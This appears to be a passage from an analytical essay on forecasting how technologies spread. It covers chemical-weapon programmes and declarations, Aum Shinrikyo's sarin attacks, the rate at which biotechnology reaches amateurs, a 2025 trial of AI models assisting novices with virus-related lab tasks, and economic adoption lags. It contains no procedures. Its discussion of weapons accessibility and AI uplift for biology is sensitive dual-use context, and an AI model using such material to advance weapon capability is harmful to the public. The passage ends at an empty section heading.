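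Protection against gas spread faster than gas weapons did. Britain issued 2.5 million gas helmets in June 1915, three months before it could launch its own gas attacks. A forecaster estimating how much time defenders have should record when defences were introduced as well as when other countries copied the weapon.

### Nerve agents and state programmes

The spread of nerve agents looks very slow if the end event is use in battle, and much faster if it is possession. The United States and the Soviet Union made tens of thousands of tons of them during the Cold War, according to Tucker (2010). In the early 1950s chemists at the British company ICI, also looking for a pesticide, found a compound too toxic for farms and passed it to the government's chemical warfare laboratory. It became the first of the V-series, the family that includes VX. At least three countries other than Germany were thus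 working with nerve agents within about twenty years of the discovery, but none of them used the agents in battle before Iraq did. The 48 years in the table mostly reflect restraint and which wars were fought, and have little to do with difficulty.

The closest later parallel to 1915 is Iraq's war with Iran, in which Iran took years to follow Iraq in acquiring chemical weapons. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) dates Iraq's first stockpile to 1983, the start of Iran's programme to 1985 and Iran's first stockpile to 1987. The delay was partly Iran's choice. According to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts*, Iran refrained from chemical attacks in the early years of the war, reportedly because of its supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini.

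Poor Toulabi gives both a starting date and a date of first possession for ten programmes. Half of them took five years or less, but North Korea's 28 years raise the mean to 7.8. That is no faster than the early nuclear projects, which averaged about seven years, although a chemical weapon is much easier to make. Many chemical programmes were small and had modest aims, such as poisoning political opponents, so their length may reflect the government's effort more than the difficulty of the task. Later programmes were not noticeably faster. The median is five years for the three that began before 1970 and six for the seven that began later.

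These figures cover only successful programmes, and the dates are uncertain. In an earlier dataset by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang, Syria took two years from starting a programme to possessing weapons, and Egypt took 18. Poor Toulabi puts Syria at six years and Egypt at five. For the nine states dated in both sources, the median is still five years in each. Errors of this size are tolerable when forecasting a typical programme, but not when using Syria as the only analogue.

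### Suspected and declared possessors

For chemical weapons, unlike nuclear ones, the numerator (states that have the weapons) is as uncertain as the denominator (states that could make them). In 1989 William Burns, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Senate that around 20 states had enough chemical industry to make lethal agents in militarily significant amounts, but that only five or six had stockpiled that much. Later that year Richard Clarke, another US official, told a conference that 22 nations had chemical weapons ready for use. Within days he and his deputy described the 22 as states suspected of having the weapons or of being capable of having them.

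In *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment compared 11 published lists of suspected chemical weapon states. It named the 11 states that appeared on at least two-thirds of the lists and warned readers not to treat the result as authoritative. The lists were not independent, since several drew on the same American officials.

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention that year, and it took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare any they have and destroy them under inspection. These declarations, along with Poor Toulabi's research and the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* (2024), make it possible to check the accuracy of the 1993 list.

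| What emerged later | States on the 1993 list |
|---|---|
| Declared chemical weapons | Iraq, Libya, Syria |
| Declared a past programme, already dismantled | China |
| Probably had weapons until about 1990 or 1991 | Iran, Myanmar |
| Never ratified the treaty, so made no declaration | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |
| No programme in Poor Toulabi's data | Taiwan, Vietnam |

The 1993 list also missed some states that had chemical weapons. Eight states have declared stockpiles, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, names them as Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. The list left out Russia and the United States because their weapons were already public. It included Iraq, Libya and Syria but missed Albania, India and South Korea. India declared 1,044 tonnes of mustard agent. Albania joined the treaty in 1994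 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes until 2003.

Much of the overcounting comes from the word "capability", which officials used for a stockpile, a factory that could be converted, and even an army that could fight in protective suits. Reporters and scholars then repeated one another's lists until people treated the allegations as fact. Horowitz and Narang counted 31 possessors between 1945 and 2000, while Poor Toulabi traced the claims back to their origins and found 18 between 1946 and 2010. Horowitz and Narang had included Kazakhstan based on one unsupported line in a congressional report. They had also listed Iraq as a possessor until 2000, although it destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

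American assessments of Iran were similarly uncertain. An intelligence report covering early 2000 stated that Iran had stockpiled several thousand tons of chemical weapons. By late 2003 the wording had changed to "may have already stockpiled", and from 2004 the reports no longer mentioned a stockpile.

The lower count also has weaknesses. Poor Toulabi preferred open sources to government claims that he could not check, so he could miss a well-kept secret. His table also omits Albania despite its declaration. Newer datasets still draw on old lists. Our World in Data (2026), for example, cites a 2008 compilation that Horowitz and Narang had used.

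Even official declarations identify different states depending on whether they cover production facilities or stockpiles. An early tally, the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties and Signatories to The Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists eight states that had declared past or present production facilities. Only four of them are also among the eight that declared stockpiles. One of the others is Japan, which had to declare the plant that Aum Shinrikyo had used.

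### Spread in reverse

Around the end of the Iran-Iraq War, a Washington Institute study counted six Middle Eastern countries able to wage chemical warfare. A decade earlier, two had more than limited capabilities. The study concluded that it was "too late to prevent the spread". Since then, according to Poor Toulabi's data, no state anywhere has started a chemical weapons programme, and most states that had the weapons have given them up.

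His dates imply that 14 states possessed chemical weapons in 1989, if the four with unknown starting dates already had them. By 2010 only Israel, North Korea, Russia and Syria remained. Myanmar, Iran, Iraq and Yugoslavia stopped counting as possessors before the treaty was signed, and South Africa, China, India, South Korea, the United States and Libya did so between 1993 and 2004.

The treaty was therefore an important cause but not the only one. Iraq disarmed after losing a war, and Yugoslavia's generals closed their programme as the country broke up. South Africa's outgoing white government did not want its successor to inherit the weapons, and Libya traded its stockpile for relief from sanctions. The treaty may still have influenced some earlier decisions, since France gave up its stockpile in 1988 because it expected to join.

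The share of states that have ever had chemical weapons levelled off around 1990, while the number holding them fell by about 70%. A logistic curve cannot represent that fall because it never declines, so a forecaster also needs a rate of exit. From 1989 to 2010, ten exits occurred in about 156 state-years of possession, or roughly 6% a year. Applying that rate to another technology would be risky, because four of the ten exits came in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. A state's chemists also keep their knowledge after it gives up its stockpile, so it could probably rearm faster than another state could acquire chemical weapons for the first time.

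Destroying the weapons took much longer than renouncing them. Poor Toulabi dates the end of American possession to 1997, when the stockpile came under international supervision, but workers in Kentucky did not destroy the last sarin rocket until 7 July 2023. That completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which totalled 72,304 tonnes according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the office that carries out the treaty there. Russia and the United States had held about 94% of that total. A count of possessors treats Albania, which had 16 tonnes, the same as Russia, which had 40,000.

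By December 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Syria is the clearest case of a false declaration. It joined in 2013 and declared 1,308 tonnes of chemicals, which inspectors reported destroyed by January 2016, yet its forces went on using chemical weapons. The government that replaced the regime has promised to cooperate. In May 2026 inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

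Other cases are unresolved. The United States accuses Russia of poisoning Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020 with a nerve agent, after Russia had announced the end of its stockpile. It accuses Iran of making an incomplete declaration. SIPRI also notes allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan and Ukraine. North Korea, which has not joined the treaty, probably has a large stockpile. There were four possessors in 2010 and at least two or three in 2026, depending mainly on what one believes about Israel and Russia.

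### Aum Shinrikyo and other groups

Aum Shinrikyo was an apocalyptic sect with assets of hundreds of millions of dollars and university-trained scientists among its members. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto, killing at least seven people. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that this attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500.

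The Matsumoto attack came 58 years after the discovery of nerve agents but only about a year after the cult began serious work on sarin. The 58 years mainly reflect how long it took for a group with both the wish and the means to appear. The one-year interval is more relevant to a government that has learned such a group has started work.

The fullest study of how the cult worked is *Aum Shinrikyo*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012; first published 2011). The researchers interviewed former insiders, some on death row, and found that money and degrees brought the cult only partial success. Its biological weapons programme failed completely. It made sarin, but its large sarin plant never reached the planned output, and it prepared the Tokyo attack in a hurry as a police raid approached.

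CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports the study's main conclusion, that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's record supports his comparison, but chemical weapons were accessible only by comparison, since a rich organisation spent heavily on them and still fell well short of its plans.

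There is no reliable count of the groups that have tried to acquire chemical weapons. At least four made some effort: the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. At least two of them, Aum and the Islamic State, produced their own chemical warfare agents, and international investigators held the Islamic State responsible for chemical attacks in Syria in 2015 and 2016. Only Aum caused thousands of casualties. If that is the measure of success, the success rate is at most one in four, because the count leaves out groups that tried and gave up unnoticed. The rate is zero if success means killing hundreds of people, which no group has yet done in a chemical attack.

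After the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). More than thirty years later, no non-state group has matched Aum's casualties with such a weapon. Even if the chance of such an attack had been 50% per decade, there would be a one in eight chance of three decades without one. The record is therefore evidence against the predictions, but the forecasters may have been roughly right about the risk, with luck explaining why no attack occurred.

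## Laboratory biotechnology

*The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (Jackson, Sumner and colleagues, 2019) concluded that laboratory biology spreads quickly among amateurs and that the spread is speeding up. The study, conducted at the American consultancy Gryphon Scientific with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, traced how 22 laboratory techniques had passed from their inventors to people with little training or money. It forecast that a technique first published in 2020 would be within such people's reach less than 4.5 years after publication, and one from 2030 in less than 3.5. By contrast, if Richard Danzig was right about why Aum Shinrikyo failed with bacteria, laboratory biology should spread slowly among amateurs.

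### Twenty-two techniques

Jackson and colleagues chose to study techniques that biologists now use widely. The oldest is protein purification, which they dated to 1937, and the newest is CRISPR gene editing, from 2012. Others include molecular cloning (1973), which joins pieces of DNA and copies them in bacteria, and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR, 1985), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times.

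The team searched the internet for papers, company histories, government reports and course materials, and built a timeline for each technique from its first demonstration. Some milestones needed only a date, such as when a second laboratory repeated the work or a company first offered it as a service. For those that needed judgement, the team rated the skill and money each technique required at each stage as very high, high, medium or low. Medium skill meant a bachelor's degree or similar experience, and low skill meant nothing beyond school biology. Low cost meant that a user could work without an established laboratory, using improvised equipment such as a home-made fermenter of up to five litres.

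| Milestone | Techniques with a date, out of 22 | Median years from first demonstration | Predicted years, 2020 technique | Predicted years, 2030 technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another laboratory repeats it | 22 | 1 | – | – |
| Medium skill is enough | 22 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| A university class teaches it | 21 | 12 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Low cost is enough | 14 | 12 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Low skill is enough | 17 | 13 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
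| A company offers it as a service | 19 | 16 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The predictions come from an exponential regression, which fits a curve of this form to the lags:

lag = e^(a + b × year of first demonstration)

For low skill, b is about −0.026. The lag therefore shortens by about 2.6% with each later year of invention and halves roughly every 26 years. The curve accounts for 63% of the variation in the logarithms of the 17 lags. Extending it to 2020 gives a lag of 4.3 years.

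The first row of the table has no prediction because expert laboratories have always copied one another quickly. The median time is one year for both the eleven oldest techniques and the eleven newest. About a year is therefore a reasonable forecast for when a rival laboratory will have a new technique, and there is no sign that this time has shortened since the 1930s. Only the later stage, in which the technique becomes easier and cheaper, has accelerated.

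The medians for low skill and low cost leave out techniques for which the team found no date. A missing date could mean that amateurs still can't use the technique, or only that nobody recorded when they started. If every missing date means "not yet", the Kaplan-Meier median rises from 13 years to 15 for low skill and from 12 years to 30 for low cost. The 30-year figure is probably too high. For example, the team dated low-skill use of green fluorescent protein, a glowing marker taken from jellyfish, to six years after the first demonstration but found no date for low cost, and a technique that simple is unlikely to have stayed expensive. Still, the true median for low cost could be well above 12 years.

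### What truncation produces by itself

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their data could include only techniques that progressed, and only recent techniques that progressed quickly. They consider this a minor limitation because the trend holds across the whole period, and they cite the economists Comin and Hobijn, who found a similar acceleration across technologies in general.

The limitation is right truncation, the same problem that made later COVID-19 patients seem to die faster. Its size is easy to work out under a simple assumption. Suppose the speed of spread never changed, and every technique takes a random time that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m years. An analyst looks at techniques that are T years old and sees only those that have already spread. A share q = e^(−T/m) has not. An exponential wait has no memory, so a technique that has already waited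 T years has another m to go on average, and the unseen techniques will average T + m years in the end. The overall mean combines the two groups:

m = (1 − q) × observed mean + q × (T + m)

Solving for the observed mean gives:

observed mean = m − T / (e^(T/m) − 1)

The next table uses an m of 12 years, close to the study's medians, and compares the result with the low-skill curve. The last column comes from refitting the published lags, and the refit reproduces the study's prediction of 4.3 years for 2020.

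| Year of first demonstration | Years of observation by 2019 (T) | Observed mean if the true mean is always 12 | Curve fitted to the real lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 69 | 11.8 | 27 |
| 1979 | 40 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| 1999 | 20 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| 2012 | 7 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The last two columns are not strictly comparable, because a curve fitted to logarithms follows the geometric mean, and ordinary means would be about a tenth higher. But truncation alone would make the lag appear to fall by 70% between 1979 and 2012, more than the 58% fall in the fitted curve, so the recent part of the trend could have arisen without any acceleration. The forecasts for 2020 and 2030 extend the curve from its recent end, where the bias is greatest.

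This does not rule out acceleration. The exponential assumption makes the bias large because it implies that many techniques spread very quickly in every period. If real lags clustered tightly around 12 years, hardly any technique from 2012 would have spread by 2019, and the data would have a gap there instead of a fast case. More importantly, truncation can't explain the lack of fast old techniques, because it removes only slow recent ones. If lags had averaged 12 years throughout, some techniques from the 1950s and 1960s would have spread quickly, but no technique in the study from before 1985 reached low skill in under 11 years.

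### A fairer test

The older techniques alone show some acceleration. The five from 1937 to 1963 that have a low-skill date took a median of 27 years to reach it, and the four from 1973 to 1978 took 15. All nine had at least 40 years to spread before the study appeared, so truncation can explain little of the difference. Patchy records might explain more. Jackson and colleagues point out that missing evidence makes them date milestones too late, so they consider their estimates of speed cautious. But an internet search will probably miss more from 1960 than from 2005. If so, the error lengthens the older lags most and exaggerates the acceleration.

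A better test would give every technique the same amount of time to reach amateurs. The analyst lists all the techniques from each period, including those that never spread, and calculates the share that reached amateurs within a fixed window, such as ten years. Techniques less than ten years old are excluded, even if they have already done so. A technique that took longer than ten years counts as a miss, whether it dates from 1975 or 2005.

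The study's data allow a rough comparison. Of the 11 techniques from 1937 to 1978, none reached low skill within ten years. Two of the 11 have no low-skill date, but each took 25 years to reach even medium skill. Of the nine techniques from 1985 to 2001, five reached low skill within ten years. If the five fast cases were distributed at random among the 20 techniques, all five would fall in the later group about 1 time in 120. This is better evidence of acceleration than the regression, because it compares techniques over equal periods.

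The remaining weakness is that the list contains only techniques that were in wide use by about 2019. A technique from 1960 had almost six decades to reach wide use, and one from 2000 had fewer than two, so slow techniques from the later period are probably missing. If nine are missing, the later share falls from five in nine to five in eighteen, and the odds of getting such a result by chance rise from 1 in 120 to about 1 in 14. The list can also omit old techniques that spread quickly and then became obsolete. *Mapping the coevolution, leadership and financing of research on viral vectors*, an analysis of publications, finds that CRISPR is displacing two older gene-editing tools, so a similar list made in 2050 might omit both.

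A proper test would take its list from a source compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every new method one journal published in 1980 and in 2000. Most methods from either year would probably not have reached amateurs within the fixed window, and the shares that did might be 2% for 1980 and 6% for 2000. Those figures would be less striking than 4.5 years, but more useful to a government deciding whether to worry about a newly published method. The fixed window would also help with other kinds of record, but not with those that start late, such as some catalogues of software exploits, because they miss the early years of older cases.

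### Whether CRISPR is typical

CRISPR, which lets a biologist cut DNA at a chosen place, is the example people usually think of when they talk about fast-spreading biotechnology. Jackson and colleagues cite it as proof that a technique can quickly become ubiquitous. By their dating, it required little skill or money after four years.

Zinc-finger nucleases, which the team dates from 2001, and TALENs, which it dates from 2010, did the same job as CRISPR. The team found no evidence that either ever became usable with low skill or at low cost. The reason is mostly how the tools find their target. According to *The Expanding Dissemination and Distribution Patterns of Diverse CRISPR Plasmids by Addgene*, the older tools needed a new protein for each target, whereas CRISPR needs only a new guide, a short piece of RNA that leads the cutting enzyme to the right place. Making a new guide is routine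 work, unlike designing a protein.

CRISPR also had a ready-made distribution network. Addgene, a nonprofit repository, stores plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry the tools) and sends them to other laboratories. In the interview *Accelerating research through reagent repositories*, the gene-editing researcher Keith Joung recalls that his consortium, which started in 2005, used the repository to share zinc-finger tools. Since these older tools used the same network, the network alone can't explain why CRISPR overtook them. It might help explain why techniques in general reach new users faster than they did in the 1960s.

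Of the three gene editors, only CRISPR is known to have reached amateurs by 2019, and a forecaster who remembers only CRISPR will think that four years is the normal time for this to happen. The failures of the other two are also hard to interpret. Once CRISPR had arrived, nobody had much reason to make zinc fingers easy to use, so their record doesn't show how long that would have taken.

CRISPR's lag also depends on the starting date. *How molecular techniques are developed from natural systems* (Ronai, 2023) argues that techniques of this kind develop in four phases, beginning with the discovery of a biological phenomenon. Biologists first noticed CRISPR sequences in bacteria in 1987, 29 years before the technique reached low-skilled users. A security official may care less about CRISPR than about the ability to edit genes by any method, which started with zinc fingers in 2001. Measured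 from that year, the lag was 15 years, close to the median for all the techniques. The four-year figure is correct for CRISPR as the last and easiest of three tools, and it is suitable for forecasting the spread of a new technique that simplifies something experts can already do.

The study's forecast doesn't depend heavily on CRISPR, however. Without it, the fitted curve predicts 4.7 years for a 2020 technique instead of 4.3. If zinc fingers and TALENs are added back with lags of 17 and 8 years, the shortest lags consistent with no low-skill use by 2018, the prediction is 5.2 years. Slow techniques that never made the list could matter more, but nobody can include them without knowing what they are.

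### Scoring the prediction for 2020

The 2020 forecast implied that techniques published that year would reach low-skilled users between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. As of December 2026, even the latest of them have been public for almost six years, but no one appears to have published an assessment of the forecast's accuracy.

Newer gene editors would be an easy test of the forecast, since they build on CRISPR and forecasters have heard of them because they succeeded. Base editors, which change single letters of DNA, date from 2016, and prime editors, which can also make small insertions and deletions, date from 2019. The curve places low-skill use at around 2021 for base editors and around 2024 for prime editors.

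A single technique could hardly refute the prediction. The study's confidence bands show the uncertainty in the curve's position, and individual techniques scatter much more widely around it. Refitting the low-skill lags gives a 95% range of about 1.5 to 12 years for one technique from 2020, so a technique from that year that still needed a trained biologist in 2030 would be within the range.

The forecast is also hard to score because the curve describes techniques that became widespread, so it applies only to the techniques of 2020 that will do so, and nobody yet knows which those are. Anyone defending the forecast could count each quick success as a hit and excuse each slow technique as one that was never going to spread. To prevent this, the scorer should list the new techniques of 2020 regardless of how they fared, decide in advance what evidence would count as low-skill use, and report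 the share that had it within 4.5 years. A low share would show that 4.5 years is a poor guide for newly published techniques, though it would not quite contradict Jackson and colleagues, who made no claim about techniques that fail.

### What "low skill" means

Beumer (2021) replied to the study in *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability*, accepting that it had found evidence of acceleration but objecting to calling this democratization. Scholars who study science and society use that word for involving the public in decisions about which technologies to develop and how to govern them. Beumer added that treating wide access as democratic assumes the technology is desirable, which is often what is in dispute. The research team answered that they had meant only the dictionary sense, making something available to all people.

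Beumer's objection does not change the dates. But even in the narrower sense, it matters what a person can do with an "available" technique. In 11 of the 17 cases with a low-skill date, the lag is identical to the lag for the first university laboratory class, because Jackson and colleagues treated teaching in a university or school laboratory as a sign that people with few resources could use a technique successfully. Students in a class have an instructor, prepared materials and a tested protocol, while an amateur working alone may have none of these.

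Sociologists call the gap between the two tacit knowledge. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* defines it as skill that is hard to write down and that people acquire by doing the work or watching others do it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a critique of common assumptions about misuse, lists the belief that new methods are making biology easy for outsiders as one of its "myths". Until recently, neither side of this argument had many measurements to cite.

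Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours. Participants received training only in safety and some general use of AI models. For each task, they were given a goal and had to work out the method and choose the right materials from an inventory. Three core tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, cloning DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters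 off.

Only five of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI models (5.2%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for separate tasks. Two of these tasks are also techniques in the 2019 study, so the dates can be compared with the novices' results.

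| Technique | Year it needed only low skill, by the 2019 study | Novices who succeeded in 2025, internet only | Novices who succeeded in 2025, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammalian cell culture | 1988 | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 1986 | 18% | 16% |

Nearly four decades after cloning became a low-skill technique by the study's definition, more than four out of five novices failed at it when they had no teacher. A class shows that people can use a technique competently with help, while the trial measured whether they could do so without it. For most people, competent use without help can come decades later than competent use with it. The low-skill median of 13 years is therefore a poor estimate of when a typical untrained person could use a technique alone.

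The success rates might be too low for a forecaster's purpose, because the trial lasted only eight weeks and a determined person could keep trying for years. In survival analysis, the novices who failed would be treated as censored. Or the rates might be too high, because the trial supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials and tested the steps separately, so participants never had to acquire anything or combine the steps into one project. How alarming a 6.6% success rate is also depends on how many people would try. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that governments should not rely on inexperience to protect them. The result for cell culture partly supports this argument, since more than half the novices learned the technique without a teacher.

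Experts had expected the novices to do better. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for forecasts before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, came closest, at 8% and 16%. Like the analysts who counted future nuclear powers in the 1960s, most of these forecasters overestimated how many would succeed. One of the researchers who ran the trial wrote in a personal post for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, that the result is so informative partly because it provides a baseline for novices, whose abilities had been widely disputed.

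The trial is less informative about AI because, with nine successes in total, it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The effect of AI is much larger for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI models answered biology questions 4.2 times as accurately as those without.

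A later analysis of the transcripts suggests that flawed plans, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, held participants back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND reconstructed what participants with AI did in the cloning task. Sixty of them requested materials, and the trial had recorded 56 as choosing correctly. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went to the bench with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and by 2026 newer models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

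If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 would have cloned the DNA correctly, or 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because the participants who chose the right pieces may also have been better at the manual work. Still, it suggests that some of what looked like tacit knowledge was ordinary knowledge that the 2025 models lacked. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters gave a median forecast for the group with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have adjusted too far towards a single result from models that are already out of date.

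## Two centuries of technology adoption across countries

Jackson and colleagues supported their biotechnology forecast partly with evidence that technologies of all kinds seemed to be spreading faster. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that the lag was shorter for newer technologies. If that holds generally, a forecaster should shorten any estimate based on an older technology. The size of the reduction depends on how economists estimate adoption dates that nobody recorded.

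### Dating an arrival from the shape of a curve

Few countries have a reliable record of when a technology first came into use. More often they have yearly figures, such as the number of telephones or the tonnage of ships, and these may begin long after the technology arrived. Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival date from the shape of the curve. Use of a new technology grows very fast at first and then more steadily, so a country whose growth is still slowing sharply probably started recently. In simplified notation, they fit this equation:

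m = b₁ + y + b₂t + b₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)]

m is the logarithm of use in year t, y is the logarithm of the country's GDP, and y − l is the logarithm of GDP per person. The constants μ and α come from other research. T is the year of arrival, and the adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. After adjusting for income, only ln(t − T) makes the curve bend. It rises at a rate of 1/(t − T), so it adds ten times as much growth five years after arrival as fifty years after. The constant b₁ accounts for the level of use, so having few telephones does not by itself make a country's estimated arrival date later.

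Comin and Hobijn estimate b₂ and b₃ from American data and apply them to every other country. Their 2008 draft, which found an average lag of 47 years, illustrates the method with steam and motor ships, dating the technology from an American patent of 1788. The curves imply arrival in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria, but these are not the dates of each country's first ship. Japan had steamships decades before 1901, and the equation fits Japan's figures badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet.

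The method gave usable results for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs. For most of the others, it estimated that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention. This can happen when the data are noisy, when a civil war or decolonisation disrupted the adoption curve, or when records begin too late to capture the bend in the curve.

In the draft, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shrank by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented, and this rate was almost the same before and after 1950. The internet, dated from 1983, had a lag of 8 years, so a straight line falling at that rate would reach zero for technologies invented around 2002. Comin and Hobijn accepted that "this trend cannot go on forever", and later studies measured the decline as a percentage instead.

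Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries for only 18%. A forecaster should therefore choose the analogous technology more carefully than the analogous country. A country's past lags can also be a poor guide to its later ones. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan got the telephone 25 years later than the average country, a longer delay than in sub-Saharan Africa, but they got personal computers at about the average time and mobile phones a year ahead of it.

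### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. They compared 17 rich "Western" countries (including Japan) with the rest of the world. For inventions a century apart, their estimates imply that the later one's lag was about 53% shorter in the Western group and 65% shorter elsewhere, so arrival times converged. The method takes the bend in each country's adoption curve from the leading countries. When they let the bend differ between countries, the new lags correlated with the old ones at above 0.9, so the result doesn't depend much on this assumption.

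Intensity of use diverged over the same period. After adjusting for income, Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones on average. The ratio was lower for newer technologies, falling by roughly 40% for each century later that a technology was invented. Computers reached poor countries much sooner after being invented than steamships had, but those countries then lagged further behind in how much they used them.

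The size of this gap depends on whether researchers measure use relative to GDP or per person. Comin and Mestieri measured it relative to GDP. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, updated the data and mostly measured use per person. They found strong convergence for technologies that benefit consumers directly, such as vaccines, and slower, partial convergence for those used in production. The two measures can differ because a poor country can use a lot of a technology for its income and still have little of it per person.

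Whether arrival or intensity matters more for a dual-use technology depends on how it does harm. Arrival matters most for nuclear weapons, because even one changes what other states must plan for. If a tool does harm through many small attacks, the number of users may matter more, and a short adoption lag is weak evidence about that number.

### Thirty-one technologies

Fink and colleagues added electric cars, solar power, wind power, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Their 31 technologies, again in 139 countries, have a mean lag of 41 years. Average lags are longest for steam and motor ships (119 years) and cotton spindles (117 years), and shortest for 4G (2 years). The table below groups the technologies by date of invention. For each group, the last column gives the median across technologies of the lag for the fastest tenth of countries.

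| Date of invention | Technologies | Range of average lags, years | Median of the average lags | Median lag of the fastest tenth of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1779–1840 | 6 | 51–119 | 76.5 | 24.5 |
| 1855–1892 | 6 | 38–66 | 50 | 13.5 |
| 1903–1924 | 6 | 28–48 | 39 | 21 |
| 1950–1978 | 9 | 13–56 | 14 | 11 |
| 1983–2009 | 4 | 2–8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The average adoption lag falls in every period, unlike the lag of the fastest countries. One country in ten had cars within 12 years of their invention and personal computers within 11. Much of the long decline in the average came from slow countries catching up, which agrees with Comin and Mestieri's result. Forecasts of when the first few rivals will have a technology should therefore assume less acceleration than the averages suggest.

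The paper's abstract reports that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. "Post-2000" is probably a slip for "post-1950". Only 3G and 4G date from after 2000, and their average lags are 7 and 2 years. The 15-year figure is much closer to the lags of the 13 technologies dated from 1950 onwards, which have a median of 14 years and a mean of about 17. A forecaster who took the abstract literally would overestimate the lag of the newest technologies by a factor of about three.

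Within the group from 1950 to 1978 there is no steady fall. In order of invention, the average lags are:

- oxygen steelmaking (1950), 14 years
- kidney transplants (1954), 14
- solar power (1954), 56
- liver transplants (1963), 19
- heart surgery (1968), 13
- mobile phones (1973), 14
- electric cars (1973), 37
- personal computers (1973), 14
- wind power (1978), 23

Without the three energy technologies, all the lags lie between 13 and 19 years, and the first and last are both 14. Comin and Hobijn's draft includes one faster case from the 1970s, the MRI scanner, with a lag of 5 years, but that estimate covers only 12 countries, nearly all of them rich. The big drop in lags comes earlier, between synthetic fibre (1924), at 37 years, and oxygen steelmaking.

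Fink and colleagues had 2,233 country-technology pairs, and 57% passed the quality filter. The pass rate ranged from 63 of 64 pairs for personal computers to 23 of 110 for 2G. To pass, a pair's lag had to be statistically distinguishable from zero, which is harder for a short lag than for a long one measured with the same precision. The trend calculation used logarithms, which excluded any lag of zero or less. Both rules tend to remove the fastest adopters, so the results may understate how quickly the newest technologies spread.

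### Where the clock starts

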